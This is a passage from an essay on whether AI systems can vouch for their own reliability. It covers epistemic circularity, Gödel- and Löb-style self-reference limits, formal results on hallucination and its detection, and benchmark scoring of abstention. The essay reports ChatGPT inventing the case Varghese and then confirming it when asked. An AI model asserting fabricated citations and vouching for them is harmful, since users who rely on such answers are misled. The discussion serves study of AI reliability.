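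The same goes for *Varghese*. The words "court" and "decided" have long histories in legal writing. If ChatGPT's outputs inherit those histories, its answer was about a real court and made a false claim about what that court had done. Only the name of the case had no history, because the case did not exist. Grounding would make the answer false rather than meaningless, but it would not have helped Schwartz discover that it was false. Settling which of Putnam's interpretations is correct would not have helped him either, because a sentence that is false on one of them is false on all of them.

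Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, a man who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends his replies, and he becomes a fairly normal correspondent. They think Izzy's words refer to things outside because the people who write to him belong to a community that has dealt with those things. So when he mistakenly writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, he is still talking about Peano. But if everyone who wrote to him made the same mistake, he might never discover it from their messages.

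## Whether a system can vouch for its own reliability

Izzy, the man who knows the world only through a text screen, cannot leave his chamber to check what people tell him. Some philosophers have thought everyone is in much the same position, because nobody can step outside their own mind and compare a thought with the thing it is about. If these philosophers are right, people have only internal checks, and the verification claim applies to them as much as to language models.

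### Comparing a thought with its object

The best-known statement of this worry is in the *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled on Immanuel Kant's behalf. Truth is supposed to be the agreement of my knowledge with its object. But I can compare the two only by knowing the object, so all I can ever judge is whether "my cognition of the object agrees with my cognition of the object". Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning from three premises:

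1. Truth is the agreement of a thought with its object.
2. To establish whether a thought agrees with its object, one must compare them.
3. Nobody can compare a thought with its object.

It follows that nobody can establish which thoughts are true. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus accepted this conclusion. Putnam thought it unacceptable and gave up the first premise. George Berkeley rejected the third, arguing that we can compare a thought with its object if our minds help to make the object. Vanzo argues that Kant's solution was closer to Berkeley's, since Kant continued to define truth as agreement with an object throughout his mature work.

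Donald Davidson argued in 1983 that nothing can justify a belief except another belief. The sensation of a flashing green light may cause someone to believe that a green light is flashing, but causing the belief does not justify it. If we treat the sensation as a source of information, we have to ask whether that information is accurate.

Davidson rejected scepticism because he thought that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. An interpreter works out what people believe partly from what causes them to accept a sentence. If a speaker accepts a sentence whenever it rains nearby, the sentence is probably about rain. So we could not interpret someone as having beliefs about rain, rivers and trees while taking nearly all of those beliefs to be false. Even if this is correct, it supports only a general presumption that beliefs are true, since Davidson allowed that any particular belief may be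 false. He was also writing about people, who have desires and sense organs.

The weakest part of the comparison argument is its second premise, because people can recognise a truth without inspecting its correspondence to reality, as they can recognise water without a chemical analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that knowing something doesn't require knowing that one's belief about it is true. Replacing correspondence with coherence wouldn't make truth easier to recognise, because checking whether a belief fits with all of one's others is at least as hard. Davidson later dropped the objection that we could never tell whether our beliefs correspond to reality, calling it "at best misleading" in 1987 remarks quoted in ZzzoneiroCosm's *Davidson* (2019), a thread on a philosophy forum.

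Kant's handbook, though, illustrates the argument with an example that raises a different problem. A man makes a statement in court and calls a witness whom nobody knows. The witness tries to establish his credibility by declaring that the man who called him is honest. The court can in principle find out the truth, but not by letting these two vouch for each other.

### The fuel gauge

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid made the same point about a single person. Asking a man whether he is honest would be a ridiculous way to find out, since he would say yes either way. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) gave this kind of reasoning its modern name. An argument is *epistemically circular* if it defends a source's reliability using premises that come from that source.

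Suppose someone wants to show that sense perception is reliable. She collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking, and finds that 97% of them were true. But she had to use her own perception to check them. To check a belief that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, for example, she might look at a photograph. She relies on perception in accepting her premises, but the argument is not circular in the simplest way, because "perception is reliable" isn't one of those premises.

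Jonathan Vogel's fuel gauge example, from 2000, illustrates the problem. In the day-by-day version in Barnett (2013), *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Roxanne's car has a reliable gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also believes, correctly, that the gauge reads "full", and concludes from these two beliefs that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she concludes in the same way that it was right again. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings out of ten, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

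Her conclusion is true and each step looks harmless, yet she has plainly not tested the gauge. Suppose instead that it had stuck at "full":

| Day | Fuel in the tank | Reading | Roxanne's verdict | Verdict from a dipstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | full | right | right |
| 2 | ¾ | full | right | wrong |
| 3 | ½ | full | right | wrong |
| 4 | ¼ | full | right | wrong |

Roxanne's method gives every gauge a perfect score, so a perfect score is no evidence that her gauge is reliable. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* suggests a dipstick as an example of the independent check she needs. A dipstick can also be wrong, but its reading does not depend on the gauge's.

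In a more direct case from Barnett, Raymond is on an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. Schwartz did much the same when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, although he asked about one answer rather than about ChatGPT in general.

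Barnett argues that the mistake comes before Roxanne uses the gauge to judge its own reliability. If she has no reason to think that the gauge is reliable, she isn't justified in believing on the first day that the tank is full. Anyone who says that she is justified will find it hard to stop the rest of the argument. It would be odd to say that she may believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but must stay neutral about whether the gauge is right. After ten such conclusions, she has a flawless record for the gauge, which is normally good evidence of reliability.

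If Barnett is right, a model's confirmation of its own answer deserves about as much trust as its answers to similar questions have earned. If people have compared the model's earlier verdicts on citations with court records and found them accurate, a new verdict is some evidence about the citation. Without that comparison, the model's confirmation is another answer that needs checking.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

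In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks his memory of the departure time against his memory of the timetable page. This helps only if he remembers the page correctly. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle behind the remark, that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". Wittgenstein compares consulting an imaginary table to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

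Comparing copies of a newspaper reveals only the mistakes that differ between them. If a smudge makes a headline hard to read, another copy will settle what the editors printed. It can't reveal that their reporter was wrong, because every copy repeats the same report.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports a similar point by Alvin Goldman about eyesight. If our eyes were randomly unreliable, they would give us many conflicting beliefs and we would soon notice, but if the errors were systematic, our beliefs might agree perfectly. So a source's outputs can sometimes show that it is unreliable, as when models gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation. How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on how independent the sources are, as with witnesses.

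### Forbidding circular support, or accepting some of it

Philosophers have responded to epistemic circularity in two main ways. The strict response is to forbid it by requiring that we know a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it. This rules out Roxanne's reasoning at the first step, but it also threatens to rule out learning from any source. To know that a source is reliable, we have to know that some of what it tells us is true. We could learn that from a second source, but we would first have to know that the second source was reliable, which would require a third. Our sources are limited, so we eventually run out or return to one we have already used. The ancient sceptics called this the problem of the criterion.

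Reid tried to avoid this problem by holding that we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable. But common sense is then another source, and the strict rule applies to it too. Crispin Wright suggests that we are *entitled* to take the reliability of our senses for granted without evidence, because we couldn't investigate anything if we didn't. Critics reply that this shows only that the assumption is practical. A sceptic can agree that we have to rely on our senses and still ask whether we have any reason to think they are accurate.

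Alston chose the more lenient response. He held that someone who sees a tree can be justified in believing it is there, provided she has no reason to doubt it, without first justifying a general principle about perception. She can then use many such beliefs to support the conclusion that perception is reliable. This avoids scepticism, but it makes the support too easy to get. A fortune-teller can argue in the same way that *if* crystal balls are reliable, their record shows that they are. Alston admitted that this was "to offer a stone instead of bread", since we wanted to know which sources to trust. Lynch and Silva argue in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* that he was right to be uneasy.

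He also accepted that a circular argument can't persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion, because that person will doubt the premises too. He thought it might still reassure someone who relies on her senses in practice and wonders whether she has any reason to. But the failure to persuade doubters can't be the only problem, because nobody in Vogel's story doubts the gauge. Roxanne just doesn't know whether it works, even after watching it for ten days.

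Whether to allow circular support is an easier choice for machines than for people's basic faculties. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that same source. Perception and memory are plausibly basic, so if we forbid circular support for them, we give up on showing that they are reliable. A fuel gauge isn't basic, because we can check it with a dipstick, and a language model isn't basic for a lawyer who can check its answers by telephoning a clerk. We can therefore refuse to accept the output of gauges and models as evidence of their own reliability without becoming sceptics about everything. This would change only if people came to reach the records themselves through the same models, as Izzy reaches everything through his screen.

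### A sentence about its own truth

Writers on AI often cite theorems from mathematical logic to support the claim that a system can't vouch for itself. Three of these theorems are directly relevant, and all three use a method for making a sentence of arithmetic refer to itself.

Give every formula of arithmetic its own number, as a computer does when it stores text. Some formulas have a blank, such as "*x* is even". Let d(*n*) be the number of the sentence we get by taking formula number *n* and putting *n* itself in the blank. A computer can calculate d, and arithmetic can express anything of that kind. Now pick any property B that arithmetic can express, and look at the formula "d(*x*) has property B". It has a number too, say *k*. Putting *k* in its blank gives the sentence

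S: d(*k*) has property B.

By definition, d(*k*) is the number of the sentence we get by putting *k* in the blank of formula *k*. That sentence is S, so S is true exactly when its own number has property B. Logicians call this step *diagonalisation*.

In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski used the diagonal lemma to show that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose a formula of arithmetic held for exactly the numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic. Its negation would then hold for the number of any sentence that is not true. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence is true exactly when the negation holds for that sentence's own number. That sentence would be true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible, so no such formula exists. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but not for itself.

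Provability is different because checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express "this theory has a proof of sentence number *x*". Let T be a theory whose axioms a computer can list and which is strong enough for ordinary reasoning about whole numbers, and let Prov(P) be the arithmetical sentence that T has a proof of P. Diagonalisation gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "T has no proof of G". If T proved G, that proof could be checked within T, so T would also prove Prov(G), which contradicts G. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G.

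Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, of 1931, comes from formalizing this reasoning inside T. T proves "if T is consistent, then T has no proof of G", which amounts to "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, and we have just seen that a consistent T doesn't. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be worthless anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent.

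Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. For a particular sentence P, the statement "if T proves P, then P" means that T is reliable about P. Löb's theorem is that T can prove this statement only if it already proves P. The argument uses a sentence K that is equivalent to "if T proves K, then P".

1. Suppose T proves K. It then proves "if T proves K, then P". It can also check its proof of K, so it proves "T proves K" as well. From these two it proves P.
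2. T can follow step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves K, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Joining this to step 2 gives "if T proves K, then P".
4. That is equivalent to K, so T proves K. T can check this proof, so it proves "T proves K", and with step 3 it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that could prove "if this theory proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could prove the conjecture itself, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which the conjecture is replaced by an absurdity such as 0 = 1. A theory that proves "if this theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" proves its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem only a theory that proves 0 = 1 can do this.

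### What the theorems cover

These theorems concern what formal languages and theories with enough arithmetic can define or prove about their *own* truth and provability. They don't address whether a tank is full or a court decided a case. Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would not settle either question. Roxanne lacks a measurement, which a theorem about arithmetic can't provide.

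The theorems also allow partial checks. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, proves that any finite set of its own axioms is consistent. Arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Dan Willard constructed some weaker theories that prove their own consistency, though they can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

A stronger theory can often be used to check a weaker one. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, though this won't convince someone who doubts Peano arithmetic, who has even more reason to doubt set theory. Both theories are only systems for manipulating symbols, so the proof comes from outside Peano arithmetic but not from the physical world. Gödel's theorem is therefore poor support for the view that systems of symbols need contact with physical things.

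Even if no method can verify every system, some method may be able to verify a particular one, and a common misuse of such results is to overlook this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws on Gödel, Rice's theorem and Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that "absolute" verification of an AI system's alignment is a "structural impossibility". By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. But engineers have proved the functional correctness of particular programs, including the seL4 kernel, because they can choose to write a program whose behaviour they are able to prove. Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite structures of every size, while any given computer has a fixed size. A particular AI system might still be impossible to verify in practice, but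 these theorems alone don't show that it is.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more careful comparison. It presents Gödel's theorems as "a historical analogy" for its results, which do not follow from the theorems.

### Systems that make no false claims

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, apply Gödel's method to AI systems directly. They consider systems that either answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

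- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan's main result is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in these senses. In one of their examples, a system A has to decide whether a program is *well-behaved*, meaning that it always stops eventually. They write a program that takes two inputs, another program P and a supposed record of A examining P. Their program checks that the record is genuine and that it ends with A classing P as well-behaved. If either check fails, the program stops. Otherwise, it runs P on the same two inputs and then gives a different output from P's.

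This program always stops if A is accurate. It runs P only when A has classified P as well-behaved, and then P will stop. But an accurate A can never classify the program itself as well-behaved. If it did, someone could give the program a copy of itself and the record of that verdict. The program would then have to finish running itself on the same inputs before it could finish, so it would run forever and the verdict would be false. A must therefore abstain, even though anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program is well-behaved.

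Retraining A to classify this program correctly doesn't solve the problem, because the retrained system can't classify a new program of the same kind. Adding randomness doesn't help either. A similar result holds for deciding whether a program ever enters a harmful state, if A itself always stops and never enters one. In a version with a time limit, a short proof shows that a program won't stop within a given number of steps, but A can't output that answer unless it runs for nearly that many steps itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also relax accuracy to a loose form of calibration, in which A's probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always stops, it must still abstain on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

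The result is rigorous but narrow. It guarantees that there are some problems A can't solve, but Panigrahy and Sharan accept that A might still solve a vast number of interesting ones. The problems they construct all involve running or inspecting A, though they suggest that such problems may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. The strict definition of accuracy also excludes any model that sometimes hallucinates, so the theorem doesn't explain why ChatGPT invented *Varghese*.

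Much depends on how trust is defined. The people's proof assumes that A is accurate, which A is not allowed to assume about itself. If the assumption is false, A may have approved a program that never stops, and the people's conclusion can be false too. Their advantage over A is therefore an extra premise, which is only as good as their evidence for it. Panigrahy and Sharan leave open whether that evidence comes from a proof or from testing.

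### People are in the same position

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose thought Gödel had shown that people are more than machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) restates their argument that a consistent formal system can't prove its own Gödel sentence G, but we can see that G is true. But we can see this only if we know that the system is consistent. The system itself can prove that *if* it is consistent, then G is true, and for a large and complicated system we may be unable to say more than that.

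People also have blind spots. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by agreeing with it. Everyone else can agree with it, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas. Panigrahy and Sharan note the usual objection to Lucas and Penrose, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, and don't claim that people are better reasoners overall. If someone could write a program that judged programs the way a particular person does, Panigrahy and Sharan's construction would apply to that person too. An AI system that assumed she was accurate could then solve a problem that she couldn't.

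So the theorems don't show that machines are worse placed than people to vouch for themselves. Nor does Alston's argument, since he thinks that people can't defend their own senses without relying on them. Even so, some evidence about a model is better than its own word. Alston remarks that asking a second person to look for the goldfinch hardly helps if we doubt perception in general. But when we doubt only whether one observer saw it properly, we need a second observer.

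Most doubts about a model's output are of this more limited kind. The clerk who searched for *Varghese* could not have proved from scratch that her eyes and her files were reliable. But ChatGPT had no influence on those files, so her search could have found the case or failed to find it, whatever ChatGPT said next.

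## What can be learned from true statements alone

When the clerk found no *Varghese* in the court's files, she could conclude that the case did not exist, because the files should contain every case the court has decided. A language model's training text, by contrast, leaves out most true statements, so a statement may be missing because it is false or just because nobody wrote it down. Computer scientists have worked out some of what this implies for a system that learns only from true statements, including whether it will produce falsehoods and whether it could detect them in another system's output.

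### Producing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues start from a task they call *Is-It-Valid*. They divide all the plausible statements on some subject into a set V of true ones and a set E of false ones. A classifier has to accept or reject each statement it is given. Half of the test statements are true, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false, picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements.

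Let err be the probability that the model's output is false, and err_iiv the share of mistakes it makes on the Is-It-Valid test. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures *calibration* in a weak sense, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

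The proof considers the two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose the model accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Now suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the test. If it is well calibrated, it gives about 20% of its probability to statements it rejects. The true ones can account for very little of this, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

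For example, suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so it rejects them all and gets the true half of the test wrong. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually produces a false birthday 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

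Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too little probability to the statements it accepts, scaling up all those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model toward such improvements. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before OpenAI applied reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them were the only one of their species she recorded, there is about a one in five chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet on her list.

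If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays don't appear at all. Training gives the model no information about those dates. A calibrated model still gives a date as often as people do in the training text, so it will nearly always be wrong about these people. We should therefore expect errors on at least about 20% of birthdays. The model can memorise the birthdays that appear once, so the errors fall on the birthdays that don't appear.

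The estimate is approximate because it leaves out some correction terms, which matter when there is little data. With perfect calibration and 100 million birthday statements in training, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million statements, it guarantees only about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would err about 20% of the time, so the estimate can't be raised much.

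The bound doesn't force every model to make errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes none, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free training text. A more useful system could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums on a calculator and otherwise answer "I don't know". These systems are badly calibrated, with a large δ. The one that repeats its training text, for example, gives no probability to the 20% of birthdays it hasn't read. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their theorem applies to models that match the statistics of text, as pretrained models do, though later training can change this.

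Other errors occur even though the question contains everything needed to answer it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. More reasoning was enough to correct this mistake, but it could not produce a stranger's birthday, which can't be worked out from the question.

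Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) keep this distinction in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, concluding that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors in pretraining, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not. *Innovation* (2026) reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) adds that memory is also a limit. If the facts are few and scattered at random among a vast number of plausible statements, a model with limited memory will tend to accept many falsehoods, even when the number of facts is finite.

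### Detecting falsehoods in another system's output

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program that has read only true statements could tell whether a language model hallucinates. They treat this as a game between the program, called the detector, and an opponent. The detector has a list of possible worlds, each represented by the set of statements that are true in it. The opponent secretly picks one world and shows the detector its true statements one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every one. The detector can also check whether a given statement belongs to a given world and whether the model could output it. After each new statement, the detector guesses whether all of the model's outputs are true. It wins if its guesses are right from some point on, though it is never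 told when it has reached that point.

Consistency with true statements can't rule out a world that contains all the truths and some falsehoods as well. In the paper's example, the statements are whole numbers, and each world consists of the multiples of some number. If the true world is the even numbers, a model that outputs multiples of 4 makes no errors, while one that outputs multiples of 3 does. One strategy is to cross off every world that lacks a number the opponent has shown. The number 2 eliminates the multiples of 3, of 4 and of every larger number. But no even number can eliminate the world of *all* whole numbers, because that world contains every even number as well as the odd ones.

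The sets of multiples are easy to tell apart by another method, despite a passing remark to the contrary by Karbasi and colleagues. The method is to guess that the world consists of the multiples of the smallest number shown so far, which will eventually be right. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives an example where no method works, in which the world contains either every integer or every integer except one.

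We can restate the argument with court citations. A model may output any citation from an endless numbered list, in which either all are genuine or exactly one is fake. The opponent shows the detector genuine citations in order but holds back number 7. At some point the detector has to conclude that the model hallucinates, because if number 7 never appears, it is the fake. The opponent then shows number 7 and holds back a later citation until the detector reaches the same conclusion again. If this goes on forever, every citation eventually appears, so all are genuine and the detector has wrongly flagged the model infinitely many times. If the detector instead stops flagging the model at some stage, the opponent can hold back the current citation forever, and the detector misses a fake. It fails in both cases because it cannot distinguish a fake citation from a genuine one that hasn't appeared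 yet.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when a learner could *identify* the true world from the same statements. E. Mark Gold posed the identification problem in 1967, partly as a model of how children learn grammar from hearing correct sentences. A learner that has identified the true world can detect hallucinations by checking the model's outputs against it one by one. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify the true world. It rules out worlds that lack a statement the opponent has shown, then runs the detector on each remaining world, as if that world were a model's output, to check for falsehoods. The first world on the list that passes both tests will eventually be the true one.

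In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when every world has a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its statements that no smaller world inside it fully contains. For example, the number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The world where all citations are genuine has no tell-tale, because a fake could still appear after any finite number of genuine citations. Most of the collections that computer scientists study fail the condition.

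Producing true statements is easier than judging them. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any list of infinite worlds, a learner shown only true statements can eventually produce new true statements and nothing else. In the citation example, the learner can skip the first citation it hasn't seen and output the next unseen one. If the list contains a fake, the fake will eventually be the first unseen citation, and the learner will skip it from then on. The learner becomes reliably correct without ever determining whether the list contains a fake.

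A learner can also avoid errors by saying very little. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, note that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method might produce only a vanishing share of the truths, though a later method guarantees half of them. They also show that when a collection of worlds is too large to list, the opponent can, for some such collections, prevent a learner from ever producing a new true statement.

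### Adding false statements

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every list of worlds if the opponent must also show false statements, labelled as false. The detector flags the model if any statement labelled false is among the model's outputs, and otherwise clears it. In the citation example, the fake citation eventually appears, labelled as false, and the detector is right from then on.

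Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on expert feedback, which is evidence from outside the system. The support is weaker than it looks, because every statement in their game eventually appears with a label, so the detector can rely on getting each label instead of generalising from some falsehoods to others. Human raters can label only a tiny fraction of what a model might output, so a practical detector, such as a probe trained on labelled falsehoods, has to generalise. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples it would need and what happens if some labels are wrong.

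Ordinary text also carries some information about what is false. "Einstein was born on 14 March" rules out every other date for any reader who knows that people have only one birthday. If every world on the list contained, for each statement, either the statement or its denial, no world could fit inside another, and true statements would be enough to identify the right one. But people seldom deny things nobody has claimed. For example, nobody had a reason to write that the case *Varghese* did not exist before ChatGPT invented it.

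Other researchers have looked for weaker signals that could replace labels. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, but the learner isn't told which. Suppose we know that exactly one citation on the list is fake. Every pair then contains the fake, so any two different pairs identify it, because it is the only citation they share. A learner can succeed even if a finite number of the pairs are wrong, whereas a single fake among the supposedly genuine citations can make a learner without pairs fail. In other cases pairs are useless. If no statement is true in both of two possible worlds, one true statement is enough to tell which world is real, but no number of pairs with one statement from each world is.

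*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes how a learner can make its own negative examples. The learner starts with a hypothesis that includes all the true statements and far more false ones. Nearly every random sample from this hypothesis is false, so the learner can treat the samples as falsehoods, use them to find a narrower hypothesis, and repeat. The method works because falsehoods are often easy to generate. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is wrong 364 times in 365. But the learner can safely treat its samples as false only while its hypothesis is much broader than the truth.

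### What the game leaves out

Several of Karbasi and colleagues' simplifications help the detector. It has unlimited computing power and time, every statement it is given as true really is true, and it doesn't have to deal with prompts. A method that fails under these conditions won't succeed in general under harder ones.

The opponent must also eventually show every true statement, which no training text does. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) points out that if the opponent could permanently omit some, identifying the true world would no longer be a meaningful goal, because all the statements the learner ever sees might be true in two different worlds.

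The game is also harder than the practical problem because the opponent can present the statements in the worst possible order, though this matters less than one might expect. Charikar and colleagues report that if a learner can't identify the worlds in a collection under the worst order, its error rate also won't fall to zero when the statements arrive at random.

More importantly, the detector must give an all-or-nothing verdict on whether the model's entire output is free of falsehoods, so one falsehood in an endless list counts as much as a million. The theorem doesn't rule out a program that judges individual answers and is right 99 times in 100, which would be very useful. Karbasi and colleagues list a more relaxed task, detecting whether the *density* of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, as an open problem. Their theorem is a good reason to doubt any general method that uses true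 statements alone, but it is little help in predicting how well a particular detector will do on ordinary questions.

### Incentives or architecture

Kalai and colleagues argue that some hallucinations survive post-training because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question state a confidence target t, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better. An answer with a 95% chance scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so answering is better.

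Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, reply that no reward can solve the problem. They describe the transformer, the network design behind most language models, as a "coherence engine" that continues patterns among tokens without representing the world. It must always produce another token, so in their view it cannot withhold an answer. They also argue that it has no basis for deciding when to abstain, because its probabilities reflect precedent in the training text rather than knowledge. They conclude that only an external system that checks claims and forces the model to abstain can eliminate hallucinations.

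The argument about having to produce a token is weak, since "I don't know" is also a series of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov allow that a model can learn to produce such words as one more pattern in text, but the model must produce them for the questions it would otherwise get wrong. They also say that hallucinations arise where the training text is sparse. How much text a model has read on a subject is a fact about its training, which its internal states could reflect, so it could learn to abstain on obscure subjects without any access to the truth. This would prevent many errors about birthdays, but not errors that the training text often repeats.

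Recent test results support this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The *hallucination rate* is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. A *net score* rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. In the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 to Claude's 46, with a hallucination rate of 11%.

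The table shows what these figures imply if the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It also includes two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column counts only the questions that a model answered fully.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
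| AA-Omniscience | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| SimpleQA | OpenAI model that rarely abstained | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| SimpleQA | OpenAI model that often abstained | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

If Gemini 4 Carbon declined questions at random, it would get about 93% of the benchmark right by answering every question. No model gets more than 68% right, so Carbon must mostly decline questions that it would otherwise get wrong. The two OpenAI models show a similar pattern. They were right about equally often, but the one that abstained on half the questions made about a third as many errors.

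These results are strong evidence against the claim that a language model has no basis for deciding when to abstain. They are weaker evidence that incentives are the whole explanation, because they don't show how the developers made the improvement. They also support Kalai and colleagues' point that the choice of score affects which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time.

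A low hallucination rate can also be misleading by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are still right that abstaining more selectively doesn't verify the remaining answers. About one in fourteen of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave was wrong. Artificial Analysis could count those errors because it had an *answer key*, a record of correct answers fixed independently of the model.

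## Agreement between answers as a sign of truth

People who use a language model rarely have an answer key for the questions they ask it. A common substitute is to collect several answers to the same question and see whether they agree. If the answers all come from one model, this is an internal check. A second model is an outside source, but it may have learned from much of the same text as the first, so it is unclear how much its agreement adds.

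### Three ways to measure agreement

The simplest method is *self-consistency*. A program asks a model the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and returns the most common answer. The share of samples that give this answer serves as a confidence score. If 40 of 50 samples give 12, the program returns 12 with a score of 0.8. As Ding notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), such voting generally makes answers more accurate, and developers also use the score to decide which answers to accept.

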